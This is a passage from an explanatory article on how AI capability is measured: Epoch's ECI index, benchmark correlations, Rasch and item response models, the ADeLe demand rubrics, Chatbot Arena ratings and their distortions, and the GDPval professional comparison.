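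The fit uses no information about release dates, computing power or developers. So when ECI rises in a fairly straight line over time, that pattern comes from the scores and the curve, not from an assumption that progress is steady.

### Do models differ along a single line?

A single capability number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks (15 according to Epoch's notes on the analysis), the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

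The correlations arise partly from comparing models from different years. Nearly any test will rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Epoch acknowledges that benchmarks tend to agree more when they cover models with a wide range of release dates. Agreement between benchmarks on models released within a few months of each other would be stronger evidence, and it is also what a buyer choosing between current models needs.

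Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that, after removing the general dimension, the most important remaining pattern was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and maths. The title calls this pattern "Claudiness", and it is common among Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues found something similar in their equation's prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

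*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents and found much less agreement among them. It ranked the models on each benchmark and looked for the single pattern that explained the most variation in the ranks. That pattern explained only 25% to 34% of the variation. It would have explained nearly all of it if every benchmark had ranked the models alike.

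However, most models in that analysis had results on only some of the benchmarks, and Krsteski and colleagues filled each gap with the benchmark's average rank. A strong model therefore looks average on any benchmark it wasn't tested on, which makes the benchmarks appear to agree less than they do. When they grouped the benchmarks into five kinds of work, the leading pattern explained 55%. The true figure is hard to estimate without more complete data, but these results don't support treating ECI as a full description of a model.

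### Checks against other scales

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scores could predict METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models METR had measured to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. It predicts a time horizon of about 181 minutes for GPT-5, between the 138 minutes METR measured on its original suite and the 214 minutes it measured on Time Horizon 1.1.

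Individual benchmarks usually did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both scores, and a high value can easily occur by chance with so few models.

Because both measures have risen steadily since 2023, some of this agreement would appear even if they measured quite different abilities. The comparison is more useful for explaining why the two charts look different. ECI tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, so it rises in roughly a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially. The different shapes don't mean that the two measures disagree about how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The line fitted by Ho and colleagues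 implies between 4.5 and 5.5 points per doubling, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor.

ECI also agrees with other indices built from benchmark scores. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), it has a correlation of 0.95 with a capability measure based on a different set of benchmarks, across 118 model versions. The leading edge also advanced at similar rates on the two scales: 1.16 standard deviations a year on ECI and 1.24 on the other measure, for the models they had in common. (A standard deviation here is the typical spread among those models, so the comparison doesn't depend on either scale's units.)

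*Messier* provides a more independent check because it uses results on 11,891 individual tasks instead of benchmark averages. Krsteski and colleagues fitted their own capability scale to these results and compared it with ECI for 74 models. The rank correlation was 0.84. It was 0.85 for coding alone and 0.84 for maths alone, using Epoch's separate indices for those subjects.

That is good evidence that ECI's rough ordering doesn't depend on the details of Epoch's method. The two data sets overlap, though, since at least six of the 30 benchmarks in *Messier* were also among the 38 that Ho and colleagues used. A rank correlation also reflects only the order of models, so doubling all the gaps between scores above 150 would leave it at 0.84.

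### Is a ten-point gain always the same size?

Epoch AI describes ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Comparing rates of progress requires a scale with this property, called an interval scale. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with ECI, just as the time horizon does not.

Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no existing measure of AI capability is such a scale. The sizes of the gaps in ECI come from its link function, the curve assumed to connect capability with scores. Going from 50% to 73% is the same gain as going from 88% to 95% on the logistic curve, but more than three times the gain on a straight line.

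Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864).

The choice between these two curves probably makes little difference to the long-run trend. As models improve, they pass through the steep middle of one benchmark's curve while nearing the top of another's, so distortions on different tests partly cancel out. The choice could matter more for the gap between two recent models if that gap depends mostly on a few tests where scores are near the maximum.

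A more basic problem is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. If each curve could have its own shape, we could stretch any part of the capability scale and redraw the curves to fit the same scores, so only the order of the models would be fixed. Real benchmarks have no obvious reason to share a shape. A test made of 100 similar questions should have a steep curve, while one with 50 easy questions and 50 very hard ones should have a flat stretch in the middle, after models have mastered the easy half.

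We can still give Epoch's claim a fairly exact meaning. If the logistic curve is right, a gain of ten ECI points always multiplies a model's odds of success on WeirdML by about 2.2 and its odds on ARC-AGI by about 8, whatever its starting scores. Equal gains in ECI therefore multiply the odds on any given benchmark by the same factor. If this regularity holds, it is enough to predict benchmark scores. Calling two equal ECI gains equally impressive also requires assuming that we should judge gains by how much they multiply the odds.

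### What a Rasch model would fix

On ECI, the same ten points are worth very different amounts on different tests, because the tests have different slopes. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, removes the slopes. It is the item response formula with the discrimination set to 1 for every question, so questions differ only in difficulty. One unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question, easy or hard. If one model has four times another's odds on one question, it has four times the odds on all of them. The comparison no longer depends on which questions somebody chose, which gives the unit a much clearer meaning. (Elo ratings in chess use essentially the same equation, with an opponent in place of the question.)

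Tests like this are hard to find. ARC-AGI's slope is more than two and a half times WeirdML's, so no Rasch scale could fit both well. An evaluator would have to keep only questions with nearly equal slopes and throw out some that people care about.

*Messier* uses a Rasch model for its scale, which assumes that all tasks have the same slope. When Krsteski and colleagues let the slopes vary, the new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. The choice therefore hardly affects the order of the models, but this doesn't show that the tasks really have equal slopes or that the gaps between models are the right size.

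Even a perfect set of questions would give us good units only for measuring the ability to answer those questions. Suppose every question on a chemistry exam fits the Rasch model, and an AI model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year. Suppose also that we care about how well it can plan an experiment with 20 steps. Each step is as hard as a typical exam question, the steps succeed or fail independently, and one mistake ruins the plan.

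| Year | Exam questions answered correctly | Plans with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 89% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 41% |
| 4 | 98% | 72% |

Progress on the Rasch scale is steady. The AI model is useless for planning in the first year and usually succeeds by the fourth, with most of the improvement coming after the second year. With a different job, such as answering simple questions from students, most of the benefit might have come before the first year. Progress on the Rasch scale need not match progress in usefulness at a job, because the scale is based only on exam results. This is again the problem of construct validity, which better statistics on the same answers can't solve.

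### Tests written for the models of the day

People write benchmarks to distinguish between existing models, so each generation of tests is harder than the last. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are widely used and not yet saturated, which reinforces the pattern. Ho and colleagues found that benchmark difficulty has risen over time along with model capability.

Lewis worries that the steady rise in ECI could partly reflect how people write benchmarks. The reply is that harder benchmarks don't automatically raise ECI scores, because the fit estimates difficulty from models tested on both old and new benchmarks. If a new benchmark were only slightly harder than an old one, those models would score only slightly lower on it, and the fit would give it a similar difficulty.

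This reply is right, but it depends on the benchmarks having enough models in common and on their curves all having the same shape. In the three-model example, the new model led the middle one by either 3 units or 1.5, depending on a slope that the data couldn't determine. The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place because few models have done well on them yet. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of those benchmarks.

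New tests might also change which abilities the index measures. Imagine that models have two abilities, recalling facts and reasoning through several steps. An old model has 2 units of recall and none of reasoning, and a new one has 2.5 units of recall and 3 of reasoning. The gain between them depends on how much weight the tests give to reasoning:

| Weight on reasoning | Old model | New model | Gain |
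|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

If developers start training models to reason and benchmark writers respond with reasoning tests, the index will give more weight to the ability that is improving fastest. Lewis suggests this may explain why ECI has risen faster since 2024.

Evaluators could defend the shift on the grounds that people write reasoning tests partly because they want models that can reason. An index weighted mostly toward trivia would miss something important about recent models. But part of a rise in ECI could come from a change in what the index measures, and the chart cannot show how much.

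Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the choice of benchmarks by dropping some of them at random, 100 times. The estimated growth rate had a median of 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that no single benchmark has much influence on the estimate. The method doesn't test for a tilt towards reasoning, because random removal leaves the mix of old and new kinds of test about the same on average. Repeating the fit with a fixed mix of subjects in every period would be a better check for that.

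Developers can also train for particular tests. Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks on which large AI companies had reported results with ten on which they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large, so the gap isn't evidence of widespread gaming. With only 19 benchmarks, though, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

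Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models (models anyone can download) optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. If so, ECI would understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI also worries that companies may report only their best results, so it runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

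### Thin data

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from which to estimate 253 capabilities, difficulties and slopes. That is 19% of the 6,802 scores they would have had if all 179 models had taken all 38 benchmarks. By comparison, a typical exam board might have thousands of students answering hundreds of questions. Many of the scores also came from different laboratories using different prompts and software, so some of the differences between models come from how people tested them. Epoch AI calls the method an early attempt and wants to make scores more comparable.

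A similar scale in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) measures some models much more precisely than others. It covers 782 models and starts from ten anchor benchmarks, which keep the scale fixed as older tests drop out and newer ones come in. The median standard error of a model's capability estimate is 0.135, but the errors range from 0.033 to 3.337, a difference of about 100 times. A chart that shows the best-measured and worst-measured models as identical dots would be misleading.

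Epoch's four-score minimum and its 90% intervals help with this problem. But the intervals assume that the equation and the choice of benchmarks are right, so a different curve or another reasonable set of tests could move a model's score outside its interval.

### Giving models more than one ability

If models have different strengths, each model can be given several capability numbers. Multidimensional item response theory does this by replacing C with a sum of abilities, weighted differently for each test. In a model with two abilities, a coding benchmark might put 80% of its weight on programming and 20% on general knowledge, while a trivia quiz might do the reverse. An AI model that is weak in one ability can then make up for it with strength in the other.

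Epoch takes a simpler approach and publishes separate versions of ECI for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general index. A model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

Researchers have also extended ECI to four abilities and placed groups of people on the same scales as the models. Scores existed for only about 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions. These included that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Both are plausible, but the second assumes some of the progress that a chart is supposed to show.

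Measuring more abilities also doesn't produce a better single axis, because someone still has to decide how much weight each ability gets. Choosing the benchmarks for a one-dimensional index also sets these weights, but less visibly.

### Is general capability just model size?

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the general factor behind benchmark scores might largely reflect size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains.

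A standard factor model explains many scores in terms of a few hidden abilities. In one such model, a general factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns then built a model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. No single factor dominated in this model, and the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size.

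One of the comparison models makes that conclusion doubtful. Besides adding size, Kearns had converted the scores to a logistic scale. A version with the converted scores but without size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale apparently broke up the general factor. The assumed curve can therefore affect how many abilities a set of scores seems to reflect, as well as the gaps between models.

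Even if model size did explain the general factor, the factor could still reflect a real ability, just as reading tests measure reading even though children's scores rise with age. The finding would matter more for forecasting, because an index that mainly tracked size could mislead people once developers found other ways to improve their models.

### Predicting scores on unseen tests

Kearns also predicted performance on each task from the other 18. The average error was 1.16 with the new model, 1.47 with an existing method that ignores size when estimating abilities, and 3.56 with size alone (in squared units on the converted scale). The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Estimated abilities clearly add information beyond size, but there is little evidence yet that either way of estimating them is better.

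*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind. In it, 65 models answered the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, so the data have none of the gaps in ECI's. The researchers described each model by one general ability and three additional ones. For a model that hadn't been used to fit the method, a computer chose 16 questions one at a time, basing each choice on the previous answers. It then used the 16 answers to predict the model's scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6.

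The version with several abilities beat the one-dimensional version overall. But when the computer had to choose all the questions in advance, the two did about equally well until they had more than 32 questions. Apparently, one number captures most of what can be learned from a short test, and the extra abilities become useful with more questions. The main analysis left out reasoning models, so the results may not carry over fully to current models.

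Testing how accurately capability scales predict unseen scores is a good way to compare them because it doesn't require agreement on what a unit means. A scale that predicts more accurately is more useful for understanding the models, whether or not its intervals are equal. So far, the unseen scores have come from other benchmarks. The test would be more informative if it included work like the employee tasks that Epoch graded by hand, on which two models with nearly the same ECI scored 17 points apart.

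## Rating what each task demands: the ADeLe scales

A fitted index like ECI estimates how hard a test is from the scores that models get on it. In ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a language model instead reads each question and uses written descriptions to rate how much knowledge, reasoning and other abilities it takes to answer. The model being tested then gets a separate score for each ability, based on the level of demand it can meet half the time. Lexin Zhou and colleagues set out the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

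### The rubrics

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover everyday knowledge and knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences. The last two, volume and atypicality, cover what makes a question harder without requiring more skill. Volume is the time a competent person would need, and atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared online or in textbooks. Ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one, but they take no more mathematical ability, so the difference should show up only in volume.

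A further number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the answer wrong by guessing. For a question with four options it is 75%.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three example tasks for every level. On the spatial reasoning scale, copying text between documents is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. Most of the knowledge scales follow the stages of education, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5.

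To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that a group of 10^level random people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly. At level 3, the group is 1,000 people, which implies that about three in a thousand would answer correctly. That share becomes ten times smaller with each further level. They based the rule on education statistics and didn't test the questions on random samples of people. Three in a thousand seems very low for a question that requires only high-school knowledge.

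### One question on ten scales

This table shows some of the ratings for two questions. One is about a 58-year-old man and comes from MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations. The other is about a Baron Todd and comes from TimeQA, which tests reasoning about when events happened.

| Scale | Medical calculation | Baron Todd |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (finding the relevant details) | 2 | 3 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 2 |
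| Logical reasoning | 3 | 2 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 0 |
| Applied sciences, including medicine | 5 | 0 |
| Natural sciences | 4 | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0 | 3 |
| Atypicality | 3 | 3 |
| Volume | 2 | 2 |

The medical question involves a calculation, but the arithmetic is only level 2. If a model fails, the ratings suggest that it probably lacked medical knowledge, which we couldn't infer from the score alone.

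### Who does the rating

Zhou and colleagues took 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks and kept 16,108 questions after removing those that seemed faulty or hard to grade. GPT-4o rated each question on one scale at a time. They gave it the rubric and the question, and asked it to reason step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people per question. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise the majority rating stood. Agreement between the final human ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would give, and was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75. Before any discussion, the people's agreement with one another averaged 0.83.

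These results are good, but all five people were authors of the paper, and outsiders might read the rubrics differently. Some of the agreement was also easy to reach, since people and GPT-4o both gave more than half of the sample a 0 on spatial reasoning.

The choice of language model seems to matter little, as long as the model is capable. In the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, DeepSeek-V3 reaches an agreement of 0.83 with the human consensus, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reaches 0.74.

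### From success rates to an ability profile

Most questions need several abilities at once, which makes it hard to measure any one of them. ADeLe therefore counts a question towards a scale only if no other scale rates it higher. The medical question above counts towards applied sciences, where it is level 5, but not towards logical reasoning, where it is level 3.

The researchers then work out the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve, as in item response theory. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. (They actually calculate it as the area under the curve, which is about the same for strong models and can't be negative for weak ones.)

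For knowledge of natural sciences, 3,785 questions pass the filter. Llama 3.1 405B answers 62% of them correctly and gets an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower the model's accuracy to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at each level or its ability. This is an advantage over percentage scores, which depend on how many questions there are at each level.

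The method works less well for the strongest models. No question is rated above 5, so if a model still succeeds more than half the time at level 5, its ability score has to be extrapolated from the curve. The fit assumes that success drops to zero by a hypothetical level 20, and this assumption gets half of the total weight. A score of 7 therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

### Equal totals, different profiles

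Two of the 15 models in the study did almost equally well overall. Llama 3.1 405B answered 68.3% of the questions correctly, and a DeepSeek model with only 14 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, answered 69.8%. Across the study, very large models scored highest on knowledge, while reasoning models, including small ones like DeepSeek's, were better at logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information. Llama is therefore probably the better choice for someone who wants obscure facts, and the DeepSeek model for someone who wants logic puzzles solved.

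We can see how this happens with a simple formula that the researchers tried. It subtracts the question's demand from the model's ability on each scale, turns each gap into a chance of success with the logistic curve, and combines the chances with a geometric mean. For two scales, that means multiplying the two chances and taking the square root. Suppose model A has an ability of 5 in knowledge and 3 in logic, and model B has the reverse:

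| | Question needing knowledge 5, logic 3 | Question needing knowledge 3, logic 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 32% | 41% |
| Model B | 32% | 50% | 41% |

If the formula used an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean, every prediction in the table would be 50%, because a strength in one ability would fully make up for a weakness in the other. On the real data, a formula between these two predicted slightly better than either, which fits the common-sense view that strengths only partly make up for weaknesses.

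### Predicting success on new questions

A more accurate method is to train a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor takes a question's 18 ratings and its unguessability, and outputs the chance that the model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues compared these predictors with two that use the text of the question. One averages numerical codes for the words, and the other is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for this task.

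The table shows how well each predictor separates successes from failures. Each number is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Word codes | Trained Llama |
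|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings are most useful on unfamiliar material, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to use a model for a new job. They also give more realistic probabilities, which were off by about 4 percentage points on average on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 11 for the word codes and 12 for the trained Llama.

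Predictions were worse for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. One likely reason is that the battery has few questions hard enough for o1 to fail. The newest models in the study are now almost two years old, so this problem is probably worse for current models.

Much of this success is possible with fewer than 18 scales. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. This single rating scored 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The full set of ADeLe ratings scored about 0.11 higher on unfamiliar tasks but only 0.05 higher on unfamiliar benchmarks. Six of the 19 numbers do almost as well as the full set on unfamiliar benchmarks (0.742 against 0.747), though the most useful ones differ somewhat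 between families of models.

The ADeLe Team argues that a single dimension has limited power to explain or predict results. Its own figures support the weaker claim that extra dimensions help, but one well-chosen number provides most of the predictive power. As with the 16-question tests in the previous section, measuring many abilities is more useful for understanding why a model fails than for predicting how often it will.

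### Benchmarks that test something else

The ratings also help check a benchmark's construct validity, because they show which abilities its questions require. A benchmark can fall short by requiring abilities it isn't supposed to test, or by covering too narrow a range of difficulty in the ability it targets.

A set of Chinese civil service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but answering them also takes considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a low score could reflect a weakness in any of these abilities. TimeQA and two similar tests of reasoning about time have a different problem, which is that their questions are all about equally difficult.

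The ADeLe Team later compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to measure with the abilities that their ratings show they measure. For each benchmark, the team listed every ability in either group, and the score appears to be the share of that list found in both groups. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest, at 40%. Nine of the 14 scored zero, including the LSAT, the SAT and a benchmark called "Reasoning".

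A score of zero is not as bad as it sounds, because ADeLe's standard for measuring an ability properly requires enough questions at every level. A logic test with only level 3 questions can't distinguish a model with an ability of 4 from one with an ability of 5, but it can still show whether a model can answer level 3 questions. The results are better evidence that benchmark names are unreliable than that the benchmarks are useless.

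Much of a benchmark's difficulty may have little to do with any of the abilities. A predictor that used only volume, atypicality and unguessability scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Some of its success is explained by the fact that long and unusual questions tend to be demanding in other ways too.

### Following models over time

A later analysis used the scales to track progress across 21 language models. It combined the 18 scales into ten groups, plotted each model's scores against its release date, and fitted a straight line to the models that matched or beat all earlier ones.

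The lines fitted well for every group except attention and showed no sign that progress had sped up or slowed down. On all ten, both the trend and at least one model had passed level 5. The lines were bound to rise, because the analysis left out any model that did worse than an earlier one. Straight lines through a few leading models are also a poor way to detect a change of pace, especially when the latest scores are extrapolations beyond level 5. The data include no Claude models and no tests in which models use tools.

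The analysts also placed students on the scales, using 183 questions from TIMSS, an international maths and science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. They imagined a student who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of students get right and fails all the others. This should correspond roughly to a student at the edge of the top fifth. By mid-2024 the best models had passed this imaginary student in all seven groups where a comparison was possible. The comparison is approximate because real students miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right. A separate project aims to tie the levels to the world's population, but the analysts considered its extrapolations too fragile to use.

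The volume scale can be related to METR's time horizon. Except at the bottom, each level means about ten times as much human working time as the one below, and level 5 means at least 16 hours. A steady rise over time on this scale is therefore exponential growth in hours, which is also what METR finds.

This gives METR's trend only limited support. METR timed people on many of its tasks, whereas the ADeLe times are a language model's guesses from reading the questions. Only 48 of the 16,108 questions have a volume of 5. The questions are also written ones with short answers, so performance on them is little evidence of whether a model could carry out a two-day project.

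### Fixed difficulty, but no ranking

Adding models to ADeLe doesn't change the scores of older ones. Epoch, by contrast, has to refit its index when it adds models or benchmarks, and each refit can change the older models' scores.

ADeLe's scores still depend somewhat on the mix of questions, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a question needs level 4 in formal sciences, which include maths, and level 3 in natural sciences. A model with abilities of 6 and 1 will probably fail because its natural-science ability is too low. ADeLe counts this as a failure in formal sciences, the higher demand, and leaves the question out of the natural-science curve. The more such questions there are, the more the model's formal-science score will understate its ability. The effect is greatest for models with uneven abilities, for which a profile should be most useful.

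A profile also can't be used to rank two models by overall capability unless one is at least as good as the other on all 18 scales. This matters little when choosing a model for a particular job, since the buyer can compare the profile with what the job requires. It is a bigger problem for charts of progress, because the rubrics give no basis for weighting the abilities.

The rubrics also don't guarantee that equal steps are equal amounts of ability. Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that these are ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They explain this as the log-odds of success halving whenever the level doubles, but the logistic curve they fit doesn't have this property. For a model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4.

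If the rule of thumb holds, each step up a scale cuts the share of people who can answer by a factor of ten. But a task that few people can do may not be hard for a language model. Few people have a graduate's knowledge of chemistry because it takes years to acquire, while a model can train on school and graduate textbooks at the same time. A model could therefore go from level 3 to level 5 in knowledge with a modest improvement, but need a much larger one to gain two levels in spatial reasoning.

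## Scales built on comparison: votes, professionals and expert researchers

The scales described so far all need an estimate of how hard each task is, which can come from human working time, the models' own scores or a written rubric. Evaluators don't need this estimate if they give a model and an opponent the same task and record whose work is better. The result measures the model's ability only relative to that opponent, which may be another model, a professional or an expert researcher.

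### Votes between unnamed models

Chatbot Arena (Arena) is a public website that has collected such comparisons since April 2023. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like, then votes for one model, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the pairs, so visitors can't vote on a model's reputation. By January 2024, Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

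Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose votes over marks out of ten because thousands of strangers would never apply the same marking standard. They first turned the votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. The expected share rises to 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for 400.

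Elo updates the ratings after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − expected share) and the loser drops by the same amount, where K is a constant such as 32. Because each update uses the latest ratings, the order of the games matters. If two players start at 1,000 and each wins one game against the other, with K at 32, the winner of the first game ends on 998.5 and the winner of the second on 1,001.5. This makes sense for chess players, whose recent games are the best guide to their current form, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change from game to game.

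Arena therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes together:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Here ξ is a model's strength. The curve is the same as Elo's (and Rasch's) but in different units, with one unit of ξ equal to about 174 Elo points. Chiang and colleagues made the change because it gives better statistical estimates.

### What 100 points are worth

If the formula fits, a 100-point lead multiplies the odds of winning a vote by 1.78, whichever models are compared. The ratings then form a true interval scale for winning votes. Analysts can check the fit: if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of its votes against C. The check could fail if, for example, voters preferred A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its friendliness and C to A for its brevity, because no set of ratings would fit those preferences.

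A model's lead over another does not measure ability in general, because it also depends on which questions visitors ask. Suppose 80% of visitors ask easy questions, which two models answer equally well, so those votes split evenly. The better model wins every vote on the other 20%, which gives it 60% of all votes and a lead of 70 points. If the share of hard questions doubles to 40%, the same model gets 70% of the votes and its lead grows to 147 points, though neither model has changed.

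Conversely, a model that gave the same information as its rival but always laid it out a little more clearly might win nine votes in ten and lead by almost 400 points. Chess ratings mostly avoid this problem because being good at chess is very nearly the same as winning games, while winning votes is only part of what people mean by a capable model.

One advantage of comparisons over marks is that they can stay stable as judges become stricter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that Arena's voters have become harder to please. Stricter voters should press "both are bad" more often, but if they are equally strict with every model, the share of votes each model wins against the others need not change.

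### Who gets the votes

Arena's ratings also depend on how the site treats competing companies. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined records of two million votes for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the version with the highest score produces an inflated score even if every version is equally good. If the random error in each rating is about 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical models will be rated around 20 points too high, on average. New votes after the release would gradually remove that error, but not any real advantage the chosen version has with Arena's voters, which may or may not help anyone else. Singh and colleagues confirmed with simulations, and by entering private versions of their own, that a company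 can raise its rating this way.

They also found large differences in how often models appeared. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. The data are valuable because companies can train on them. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts. On Arena's scale, that rise against a single opponent would equal about 200 points. Some of this may be a real improvement, since the model has learned what people ask for, but a test made of Arena-style prompts can't show how much of it carries over to other work.

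A lucky gain of twenty points could decide which of two close rivals ranks first, but it can't explain gaps of several hundred points between old and new models. Training on the site's data might explain a good part of such a gap.

Retiring models can also make ratings harder to compare. Arena's code listed 47 of the 243 public models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that the site had quietly dropped 205. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one model's chance of beating another stays the same. If visitors' questions get harder, a dropped model keeps a rating based on the old questions, so the gap between it and newer models is hard to interpret.

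Most of the study's lead authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and their counts don't depend on anyone's opinion of Cohere. After they raised the issue, Arena's operators published their testing policy in December 2024 and committed to showing models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues say the differences continued. Their data end in April 2025, so the study can't show whether Arena's practices have improved since. They want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of versions a company can test at once, perhaps at three.

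Other projects use the same kind of voting for longer work. In *DSArena* (2026), people compare complete data-science reports and give reasons for their votes. Voters can judge a chatbot's reply in a minute, but they have to read a report closely to notice errors in the analysis.

### Models against professionals

OpenAI's GDPval uses voters who do the job for a living. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, worked down from the US economy to individual pieces of work:

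1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. Within each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total pay, out of those that people do mostly on a computer. This gave them 44 occupations.
3. They recruited people from those occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each occupation has at least 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320.
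4. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. The professional's own deliverable is what the models have to beat.

The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The published results use 220 of them, five per occupation. These cover only 208 of the 1,470 job tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted for those occupations in the US government's occupational database. They also leave out work that involves talking to other people or using a company's own software.

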